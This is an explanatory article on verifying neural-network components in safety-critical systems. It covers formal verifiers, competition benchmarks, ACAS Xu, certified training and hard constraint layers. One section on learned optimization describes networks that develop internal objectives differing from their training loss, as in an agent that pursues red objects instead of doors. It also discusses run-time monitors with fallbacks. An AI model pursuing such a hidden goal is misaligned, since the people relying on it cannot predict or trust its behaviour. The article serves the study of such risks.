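# Verifying learned components in safety-critical AI systems with constraints and calibration

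## What a learned component is and what verifying it means

A learned component is a part of a larger system that maps inputs to outputs using a function fitted to data, rather than instructions written by a programmer. The function is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. Engineers now put learned components into aircraft, power grids, cars and software agents. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Verifying a learned component means producing evidence, ideally a proof, that it does what the safety of the surrounding system requires.

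People disagree about how much evidence of that sort anyone can get. The disagreement starts from the fact that a learned component, unlike the parts of ordinary safety-critical software, comes without a written account of what it should do.

### Between the sensors and the actuators

Most of these systems form a loop. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of systems that couple software to physical processes, divides the loop into five layers. Perception gathers sensor data, communication passes it on, computation estimates the state of the world, control picks a response, and actuation applies it to the physical system. Learned components appear in several of these layers. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical self-driving car in which perception alone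 uses eight computer vision components. The modules that merge their outputs, the planner and the controller may also be learned. Early errors carry forward, so a wrong position estimate affects the prediction of the next state, then the decision, then the steering.

Aviation shows most clearly how learning breaks the link between software and its requirements. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rests on a principle that *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarizes as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. If a requirement reads "sound the alarm below 500 feet", an auditor can point to the line that makes the comparison, and can ask why any other line is there. A neural network has no such line, because its training algorithm works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.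 Given inputs xᵢ, correct outputs yᵢ and a network f with weights θ, the algorithm looks for the θ that makes the average of loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) small. It adjusts the weights together, so no single weight corresponds to a single requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that the tracing objectives are "not achievable" for a learned model, but finds a way around them for low-criticality software, where the standard does not require tracing at that depth.

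Once engineers freeze its weights, as they do for most of the components at issue, a network is an ordinary function and will normally give the same output for the same input. For these components, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is not quite right to attribute the trouble to non-determinism, which it says breaks the standard's assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The paper also quotes a more exact description from CoDANN II, a report on neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that two networks can reach the same loss and still fail on quite different inputs. The loss does not show which inputs those are, and neither does inspecting the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note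 in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons lack the clear meaning that variables have in a program.

A learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written requirement. The National Academies say this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two examples gets a response between their answers.

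The committee's most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Safety engineers start with a list of hazards and reduce each risk to a level society tolerates. Machine-learning researchers often start with data collected for another purpose and minimise the average error over it, so training can improve accuracy on common cases by making more mistakes on rare ones. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems in conventional engineering reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. These figures measure different things (wrong labels on photographs and failures of a whole subsystem), but the National Academies still consider the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. They propose splitting the operating conditions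 into scenarios with separate accuracy targets, stricter where the harm would be worse, and designing the rest of the system to act cautiously when the learned component is uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

### Four components

The difficulty varies a great deal between components. A collision-advisory network for unmanned aircraft is at the easy end. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, an awkward size for certified avionics, and that an array of 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear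 of conflict" and one for each weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Every input has a physical meaning and a range, so a person can write down what should happen, and Katz and colleagues proved several such properties.

A power-dispatch predictor has more inputs and must pass a stricter test. Grid operators must decide how much each generator produces so that supply meets demand, preferably even after the loss of a line or a generator. Wind and solar output changes quickly, and *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) argues for a network that predicts a schedule directly, fast enough for real-time use. Engineers already have a test for the network's output, because a schedule that doesn't balance supply and demand is wrong however it was produced.

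No complete written rule exists for a camera-based obstacle detector, which takes in pixels and returns labelled boxes. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that if a pedestrian is defined as an arrangement of legs, torso, arms and head, each of those words needs a definition in pixels as much as "pedestrian" did. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that specifying the detector formally is circular, because stating that it found every pedestrian in an image requires a faultless way of telling from the image where the pedestrians are, which would already solve the detection problem.

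The last kind of component is a language-model agent, a network trained on text that chooses actions inside a larger system, such as which tool to run, which setting to change, or which plan to submit. *GURU* (2026) describes learned agents used to engineer and operate mission-critical systems, with a rules engine between the agents and a validated conventional algorithm. Such an agent takes in open-ended text, so even the set of possible inputs is hard to describe. The National Academies judge it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to models of this kind well enough to give meaningful safety guarantees.

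### The working vocabulary

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do, usually in the form "for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y". For the collision-advisory network, X might contain all encounters where the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and Y might contain all outputs where "strong right" has the lowest score.

A constraint is a physical law or logical rule that the outputs must satisfy. In a power grid, for example, the power flowing into each node must equal the power flowing out, and engineers call any mismatch a residual. *GENCO* (2026), a neural solver for grid calculations, reports mean residuals below 1% of the mean apparent power on one benchmark, although individual residuals could be much larger. A logical rule can be as simple as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". *Machine Learning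 with Requirements* (2023) shows a detector that labels a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) describes a driving data set with 243 such rules, on which six leading models of the time made predictions that broke the rules more than 90% of the time. A prediction can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong, as when a detector labels a red light green.

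Reference data are trusted measurements or labels that engineers keep out of training and compare the component's outputs against. An example is ten thousand street photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. People have to gather these data beforehand because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes, a system on the road has no access to the truth about whether an object is there.

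The operating domain is the range of conditions in which people mean to use the system, for instance freeways, by day, in good weather.

The confidences a component attaches to its outputs are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, if a component gives a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading and assigns it a probability of 0.99, the National Academies require that the true destination be in the set 99% of the time.

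A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It is sound if it never reports that a false property is true, and complete if it can prove or refute every property given enough time. A program that tries a million inputs and prints "proved" if none fails is not sound, because an input it didn't try may fail. A program that always prints "don't know" is sound but not complete, and it is useless because it never proves or refutes anything.

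### Three kinds of claim

People who call a learned component "verified" may be making any of three claims, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, makes nearly the same distinctions, between worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and run-time techniques.

A universal claim covers every input in a set, so one counterexample disproves it. Testing cannot establish such a claim for the collision-advisory network because its inputs are continuous. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they consider even that insufficient to show that no faulty behaviour exists.

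A statistical claim is true with a stated probability. Bensalem and colleagues give the usual definition of a classifier's failure probability, which adds up the probabilities of meeting, in use, each input that the classifier gets wrong. The sum is the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 also uses. It depends on the conditions of use as well as on the network, so an obstacle detector's failure probability can change when it moves from a sunny city to a snowy one, even if every weight stays the same. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the conditions that produced the reference data and the conditions of use.

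*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that a universal claim has less of an advantage over a statistical one than it appears to, because neither a proof nor a statistical estimate gives any assurance outside the domain or distribution it covers. This seems right, but the two claims still differ within those bounds. A detector that fails on one frame in a million may satisfy a demanding statistical claim, even though that one failure refutes the universal claim.

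A containment claim is that harm stays within a bound whatever the component outputs. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to a simpler, verified fallback controller whenever the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. For a power-dispatch predictor, the decision module could be a program that recomputes the power balance of each proposed schedule and calls a conventional solver when the schedule does not balance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds this approach attractive when the learned component is hard to verify completely, because it requires no proof about that component. The claim can hold even if the predictor is often wrong, but it depends on the decision module, the fallback and the definition of the envelope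 being correct.

### What a component pursues, if anything

None of these claims mentions goals. For some components the question of goals does arise, and it begins with the loss. Training uses the loss to select the component's weights, and once training ends, the loss plays no further part in what the component does.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They use "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on a criterion represented inside it. Training can produce a network that works this way. Its criterion is its internal objective (the paper's "mesa-objective"), which no programmer writes down. Training selects this objective only for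 good results on the training examples, so it may differ from the loss in ways that do not affect those results.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Training rewards reaching a door, so an agent that pursues doors and one that pursues red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent navigates just as well but goes to a red object instead of a door.

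Many components have no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't optimise for anything; its designer searched for a design that works. Describing the cap as maximising "behaving like a bottle cap" doesn't help us predict anything, though we can always describe it that way. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of image classifiers in general, and the collision-advisory network looks like another case. Engineers did the optimisation when they computed the table of advice, and the network compresses that table.

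Whether a component searches depends on how it works internally, and it may search even if its programmers didn't intend it to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents what it calls the first mechanistic evidence that an agent with no built-in planner can learn to plan. The agent played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers decoded plans from its internal activations and changed its behaviour by intervening on those plans.

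Language-model agents are harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what counts as a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) do not require search; they define a goal as a state that forms before the action, can be carried out by different means and lasts while the action runs. They found such states in a coding model for sub-tasks like checking whether a word is a palindrome. However, the prompt had set those sub-tasks, whereas an internal objective in the earlier sense arises from training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents.

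### Five views

Researchers hold five main views on how to justify trust in a learned component. Those in formal verification want a proof that the specification holds for every input the component may receive. Others want to build the constraints into the component, so that it cannot output an unbalanced schedule or a light that is red and green at once. A statistical school accepts that errors will occur and uses reference data to establish how often, so that the rest of the system can act on accurate confidence estimates. Engineers in the Simplex tradition leave the component unproved and limit it at run time with a monitor and a fallback. Some researchers on advanced AI argue that someone has to examine the component's internals, because behaviour can verify a hypothesis about what it aims at only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same observations, which is how *Alignment Verifiability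 in Large Language Models* (2026) defines verifiability.

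## The case for proving properties over every allowed input

Supporters of formal verification want proofs because testing a network with continuous inputs always leaves gaps. For a collision-advisory network with five inputs, testing every combination of ten values per input takes 100,000 tests and still leaves wide gaps. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a tiny colour photograph would take 10³⁰⁷² tests. A proof covers every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test.

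The gaps matter partly because networks don't always behave smoothly between tested inputs. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, warn that a small change to an input, whether from sensor noise, a disturbance or an attacker, can lead to an unsafe output. Researchers usually look for these failures by gradient search, which starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it to bring the output closer to a violation.

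Gradient search can miss many failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions whose designers hid failures where gradient search tends not to find them. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that relies on gradient search to find failures, found none. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition overall, found 45. Because the designers built these networks to defeat gradient search, the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks have failures this hard to find. But an engineer can't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that a network has no failures.

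An attempted proof is also useful when it fails. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, note that when a property is false, verifiers return a counterexample that engineers can use to retrain the network. Some standards bodies recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Fink and colleagues list three recent documents that do so, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems.

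### Bounding the output

Most of the networks at issue combine weighted sums with one simple non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes relu(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is "active") and replaces a negative number with zero (the unit is "inactive"). The difficulty in reasoning about these networks comes from the function's bend at zero, since weighted sums are easy to analyze.

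A network with two such units can illustrate the methods. Let y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. This is true because y equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in this range. A verifier has to establish this from the structure of the network.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range and pushes the ranges through layer by layer. For the upper end of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper end of its input's range and each negative weight by the lower end, then adds the results. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The method has not found a bad input either, so it can only return "don't know". The bound is too loose because the ranges do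 not record that both units depend on the same x, so when one outputs 1, the other must output 0. Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice, but in a deep network these errors accumulate.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the function stays below the straight line that joins its two end points:

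relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, leaving a bound of 1, which proves the property. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU, so a verifier can choose the α that gives the tightest result. α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent on a graphics processor to tune these α values for all the units of a network together.

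Both methods are sound but incomplete, since a bound that fails to clear the limit may simply be too loose.

### Splitting cases and solving exactly

A loose bound often becomes tight enough once the verifier divides the problem. In the example, the verifier can split the input range at x = 0. On the left half, relu(x) is always 0 and relu(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The right half gives the same result with the units exchanged, so plain intervals can prove the property after one split.

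Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier computes bounds for a region and discards it if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it cuts the region in two and repeats on each half. It can cut the range of an input, as above, or split one ReLU into its active and inactive cases. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, cuts inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. In a region where every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is linear, and a standard optimisation method gives the exact answer. Branch and bound can therefore be complete for ReLU networks, though the number of regions may grow exponentially.

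An exact solver takes a different route. It writes the whole network as a set of constraints, adds the opposite of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies everything. If no such input exists, the property is true. In mixed-integer programming, each ReLU with input z and output v gets a switch d that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·d, v ≤ z − l(1 − d)

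The constraints force v to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. The two-unit example has two switches, so there are four combinations. If both units are active or both are inactive, x and y must be 0. If only one is active, y equals x or −x and is at most 1, so y doesn't reach 1.5 in any combination. If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give the same straight-line bound as before. Solvers use this bound to rule out many combinations without trying each one.

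Reluplex, the 2017 verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues observed that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, improved bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about collision-advisory networks. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three almost at once but reached the four-hour limit on each of the other five. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases.

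The best current tools combine these ideas. For example, α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound on top of linear relaxation and, for smaller networks, passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Bounds can rule out most of them, but probably no method avoids exponential growth on every network, because deciding whether some allowed input violates the property is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed. "NP-complete" means that a proposed violating input can be checked quickly, and that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, none of which has a known fast method despite decades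 of research.

One of those problems, 3-SAT, shows where the hardness comes from. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that translates such formulas into ReLU networks, and a translation can go as follows:

1. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true.
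2. For the clause above, compute s = a + (1 − b) + c. Then relu(1 − s) is 0 if at least one part of the clause is true and 1 if none is.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these terms. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. The expression x − relu(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so let the second output add up these expressions and require it to be at most 0.

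Any verifier that can tell whether an input meets both output conditions has solved the formula.

This hardness concerns only the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 random formulas in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables, within the time limit. Worst-case hardness doesn't stop engineers from verifying the network they have, but they can't know in advance how long it will take.

### ACAS Xu

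The full ACAS Xu system takes seven inputs. Its developers restricted two of them, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost, to a few values and trained one network for each combination. That gave the 45 five-input networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each covering a whole region of encounters. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower (the advisory with the lowest score is chosen). The third and fourth forbid "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the intruder is directly ahead. The seventh forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

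The 2017 proofs were slow. Reluplex took 4.6 days in total to prove the first property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The third and fourth properties held on all 42 networks they applied to. The sixth took 50 hours on a single network, and the seventh produced no answer. Two properties were false. One was the second property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A counterexample proves that a network violates the written property, but a person still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

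In 2026 the competition organisers allowed 116 seconds per question. They posed the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The published table of running times doesn't name the properties, but its order appears to follow their numbering. If so, the second-placed tool took 8.4 seconds on the sixth property, and the seventh is false, with α,β-CROWN finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

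Some of this gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors. But SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 without a graphics processor or any splitting. The properties describe one advisory at a time, so none of these results shows that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. SuperSimple settled 1,551, nearly half, using only gradient search and linear bounds.

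The 94% figure comes from a selected set of problems. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its properties and time limits, and the rules cap most benchmarks at six hours in total, so problems that need days rarely appear. The figure also does not show how much each proof covers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
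|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace remaining-life estimates | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid schedules | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Quadrotor stability | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom object recognition | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 photograph classification | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
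| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The traffic-sign row shows that high test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network will handle small changes to its input correctly. Two of the three networks used for that row label more than 95% of German test signs correctly. Yet no tool proved that any of the chosen images keeps its label under small changes to the pixels, and the winning tool found a change that alters the label for 36 of the 45 questions.

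### Engines, grids and controllers

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from recent sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to repair parts when needed instead of on a fixed schedule. The robustness properties require the estimate to stay within bounds when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity properties restrict the direction in which the estimate can move. For example, if the readings shift by up to 20% towards more wear, the predicted life should not rise. These properties are useful when nobody knows the exact remaining life, because an engineer can still tell which way the estimate should move. The if-then properties require the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. They are the most similar to an ordinary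 written requirement, because the other two kinds apply only near particular recorded samples.

The power-grid networks predict generator schedules, and the properties cap how badly a schedule may violate the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Each question lets demand vary around a load for which a workable schedule exists. The designers had adjusted the ranges and tolerances until a simple gradient search found no violation, but α,β-CROWN still refuted six of the properties. Because these networks come from an engineering application and nobody planted the violations, the six violations are more direct evidence against relying on search than the planted failures are.

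Controllers raise a further problem. Each output changes the next input, so proving a property of one step establishes little about what happens after a thousand. Control engineers therefore look for a certificate, a function of the system's state whose behaviour over one step implies something about all later steps. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step from every state in a region that the system can't leave, then under standard conditions the system must settle at the target. A barrier function marks out a safe set. If one step from any state in the set always ends in the set, a system that starts there never leaves. Both conditions concern a single step, so a verifier can check them like any other input-output property once engineers have joined the controller, the system's dynamics and the certificate into one network.

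The quadrotor benchmark applies the Lyapunov condition to a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. Two tools settled all 80 questions, and no other tool proved any. Kaulen and colleagues relay a claim by the developers of α,β-CROWN that a new technique cut the running time for such proofs by more than half. The safety-certificate benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Its properties must hold over the entire bounded state space, whereas most image benchmarks cover only the surroundings of a few samples. Covering a whole space gets much harder as the number of variables grows. Dividing each of six variables into ten parts makes a million boxes, and dividing each of twenty makes 10²⁰. Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid certificates for large non-linear networks as an open research problem. The proofs also depend on the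 model of the dynamics, which in the quadrotor case is itself a neural network that approximates the drone's motion.

### Training networks that are easier to prove

Bounds on an ordinary network are often too loose to prove anything useful. Certified training tightens them by training the network to lower both the error on each example and an upper bound on the error over every input in a small box around it. This upper bound is usually computed by interval bound propagation. The resulting network is usually somewhat less accurate than an ordinary one.

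Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained in this way. Their standard accuracy is the share of test images they label correctly. Their certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to a stated amount. The four classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, show the cost:

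| Allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

A change of 2/255 means two steps on a scale of 255 brightness levels. Going from two steps to eight lowered the normal-width network's standard accuracy, which is measured without any proof, by 26 percentage points. At eight steps the verifier settled nearly all cases, so most of the gap between standard and certified accuracy consists of images for which an allowed alteration does change the label.

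The verifier's limits matter more at two steps. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal network, but more than twice as many unsolved cases. A mislabelled image already counts as a counterexample, so the unsolved cases should all be correctly labelled images. If the wide network is robust on all its unsolved cases, its true robust accuracy is about 74.6%, while the normal network's can't exceed 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and a company that chose between them by certified accuracy could pick the wrong one.

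Across all six classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 questions remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. The organisers drew 60 questions of mixed difficulty from this pool for the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

### How much a proof covers

Image networks lack the written rules that ACAS Xu has, so most proofs about them concern local robustness. An engineer takes one image x with a known label and asks whether every x′ within a distance δ of x gets the same label. The known label serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. One benchmark applies the idea to a simplified object detector, which must still report the same object in at least one of its boxes after any small change to the image. Grese and Pasareanu acknowledge that each guarantee covers only a small region around one point.

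In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, each region is a small range of camera movement, and the property is that a network still recognises an object throughout that range. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a shift of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement along a single line would take 50,000 such regions placed end to end, without accounting for other directions, lighting or rooms. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 93 of the 100 cases, but a moving robot would leave each proved region almost immediately.

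The largest network in the main track, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs into categories. The benchmark contains 18 questions about whether the network keeps a photograph's label when the input changes. Each question starts from one photograph and allows changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same in all 18 cases. Despite the network's size, these proofs cover only 18 photographs under the specified changes. When only a few pixels can vary, most ReLUs cannot change state, so the network is close to linear over the allowed inputs.

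Small networks can also be hard to verify. The vision transformers in the competition are built on the same family of designs as language models, but they have fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers. For changes of one brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved the required property in 123 of 200 cases, within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, although the benchmark's designers caution that it may not expose a verifier's mistakes. Transformers multiply computed values by one another, and straight lines bound these products less tightly than they bound a ReLU.

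The benchmark closest to language-model agents involves questions put to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. Researchers generate rephrasings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and ask whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 418 cases and refuted it in 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

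Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to obtain regions that they expect to be larger than those around single images. A clustering program first groups the reference data into regions whose points all share a label, and a verifier then finds how far around each region's centre the network's answer stays the same. Engineers could also store the verified regions on board, so that the system can check during operation whether the current input lies inside one.

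## The case for building constraints into the component

When a verifier finds that a finished network breaks a rule, as α,β-CROWN did for six properties of power-grid networks, engineers have to change the network and check it again. Supporters of built-in constraints would rather design the component so that its output cannot break the rule. The rule then holds for any weights that training produces, so nobody has to prove it for the finished network.

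In simple cases, a single function at the end of the network is enough to enforce a constraint. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so a network that ends in a sigmoid multiplied by 100 can't schedule a generator above 100 megawatts. This holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The final function also helps with certification, because an engineer writes it by hand and an auditor can trace it to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights.

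### Penalties only discourage violations

The more common approach puts the constraint into the training loss:

loss = prediction error + ω × violation

The number ω sets how heavily a violation counts. Constraints handled this way are called "soft", and those that the network's structure guarantees are called "hard".

A penalty leaves some violation behind. Suppose an output y must not exceed 1, but a faulty training label says 1.2. With squared errors and a squared penalty, training minimises (y − 1.2)² + ω(y − 1)² for y above 1. The minimum is at y = 1 + 0.2/(1 + ω), which is 1.1 for ω = 1 and about 1.002 for ω = 100, and stays above 1 however large ω is. The penalty also applies only to the training inputs, so the network can still violate the constraint on other inputs.

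Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) ran a similar experiment in *ENFORCE*. Their networks learned a wave whose height had to stay within known upper and lower limits, from noisy labels with a systematic outward bias. On 300 clean test points, an ordinary network broke the upper limit 15.33% of the time and the lower limit 9.33% of the time. A penalty cut these figures to 4% and zero. A network with a hard constraint layer never broke either limit, and its error (7.16% on a normalised scale) fell between those of the ordinary network (7.84%) and the penalised one (6.86%). It took about 100 times as long to run, but still only 0.02 seconds.

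Raising ω can make predictions less accurate. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, used a weight of 100 on a problem with one known equation. The average violation fell from 9.13 to 0.12, but the mean squared error rose from about 124 to 607. Their hard constraint layer reduced the violation to about 10⁻⁸, with a mean squared error of 76.

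*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that some problems have no solution once their constraints become soft. For example, the smallest value of −y subject to y ≤ 1 is −1. If a penalty of 0.5 for each unit above 1 replaces the constraint, the total keeps falling as y grows, so there is no minimum.

### Projecting the output onto the allowed set

Most hard constraint layers work by projection. The network produces a raw output, and the last layer replaces it with the nearest output that satisfies the constraints. If C is the set of allowed outputs, the formula is

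P(y) = the z in C that minimises ‖z − y‖²

When the constraints are linear equations Ay = b, the answer has a closed form:

P(y) = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The term Ay − b is the violation, and the matrices in front of it spread the correction over the outputs.

Suppose two generators must meet a demand of 100 and the network's raw dispatch is (60, 50), a violation of 10. Here A is the row (1, 1), so AAᵀ = 2, and the layer subtracts half the violation from each output. The corrected dispatch is (55, 45), which meets demand exactly.

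The projected dispatch may still be bad. If the right answer is (80, 20), the raw output is off by 36.1 and the projected output by 35.4. The balanced dispatches form a straight line, and projection moves the output at right angles to that line. By Pythagoras, the raw output's squared error of 1,300 is the sum of 50 for the distance to the line and 1,250 for the distance along it. Projection removes only the 50, because the constraint doesn't specify how the generators should share the load.

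Projection does at least guarantee that the output never ends up further from the truth, provided that the truth itself satisfies the constraints and the allowed set is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let p be the projection of y and let z be the truth. The directions from p to y and from p to z can't form an acute angle. If they did, a short step from p towards z would stay in the set and get closer to y, so p would not be the nearest point. It follows that

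‖p − z‖² ≤ ‖y − z‖² − ‖p − y‖²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the correction.

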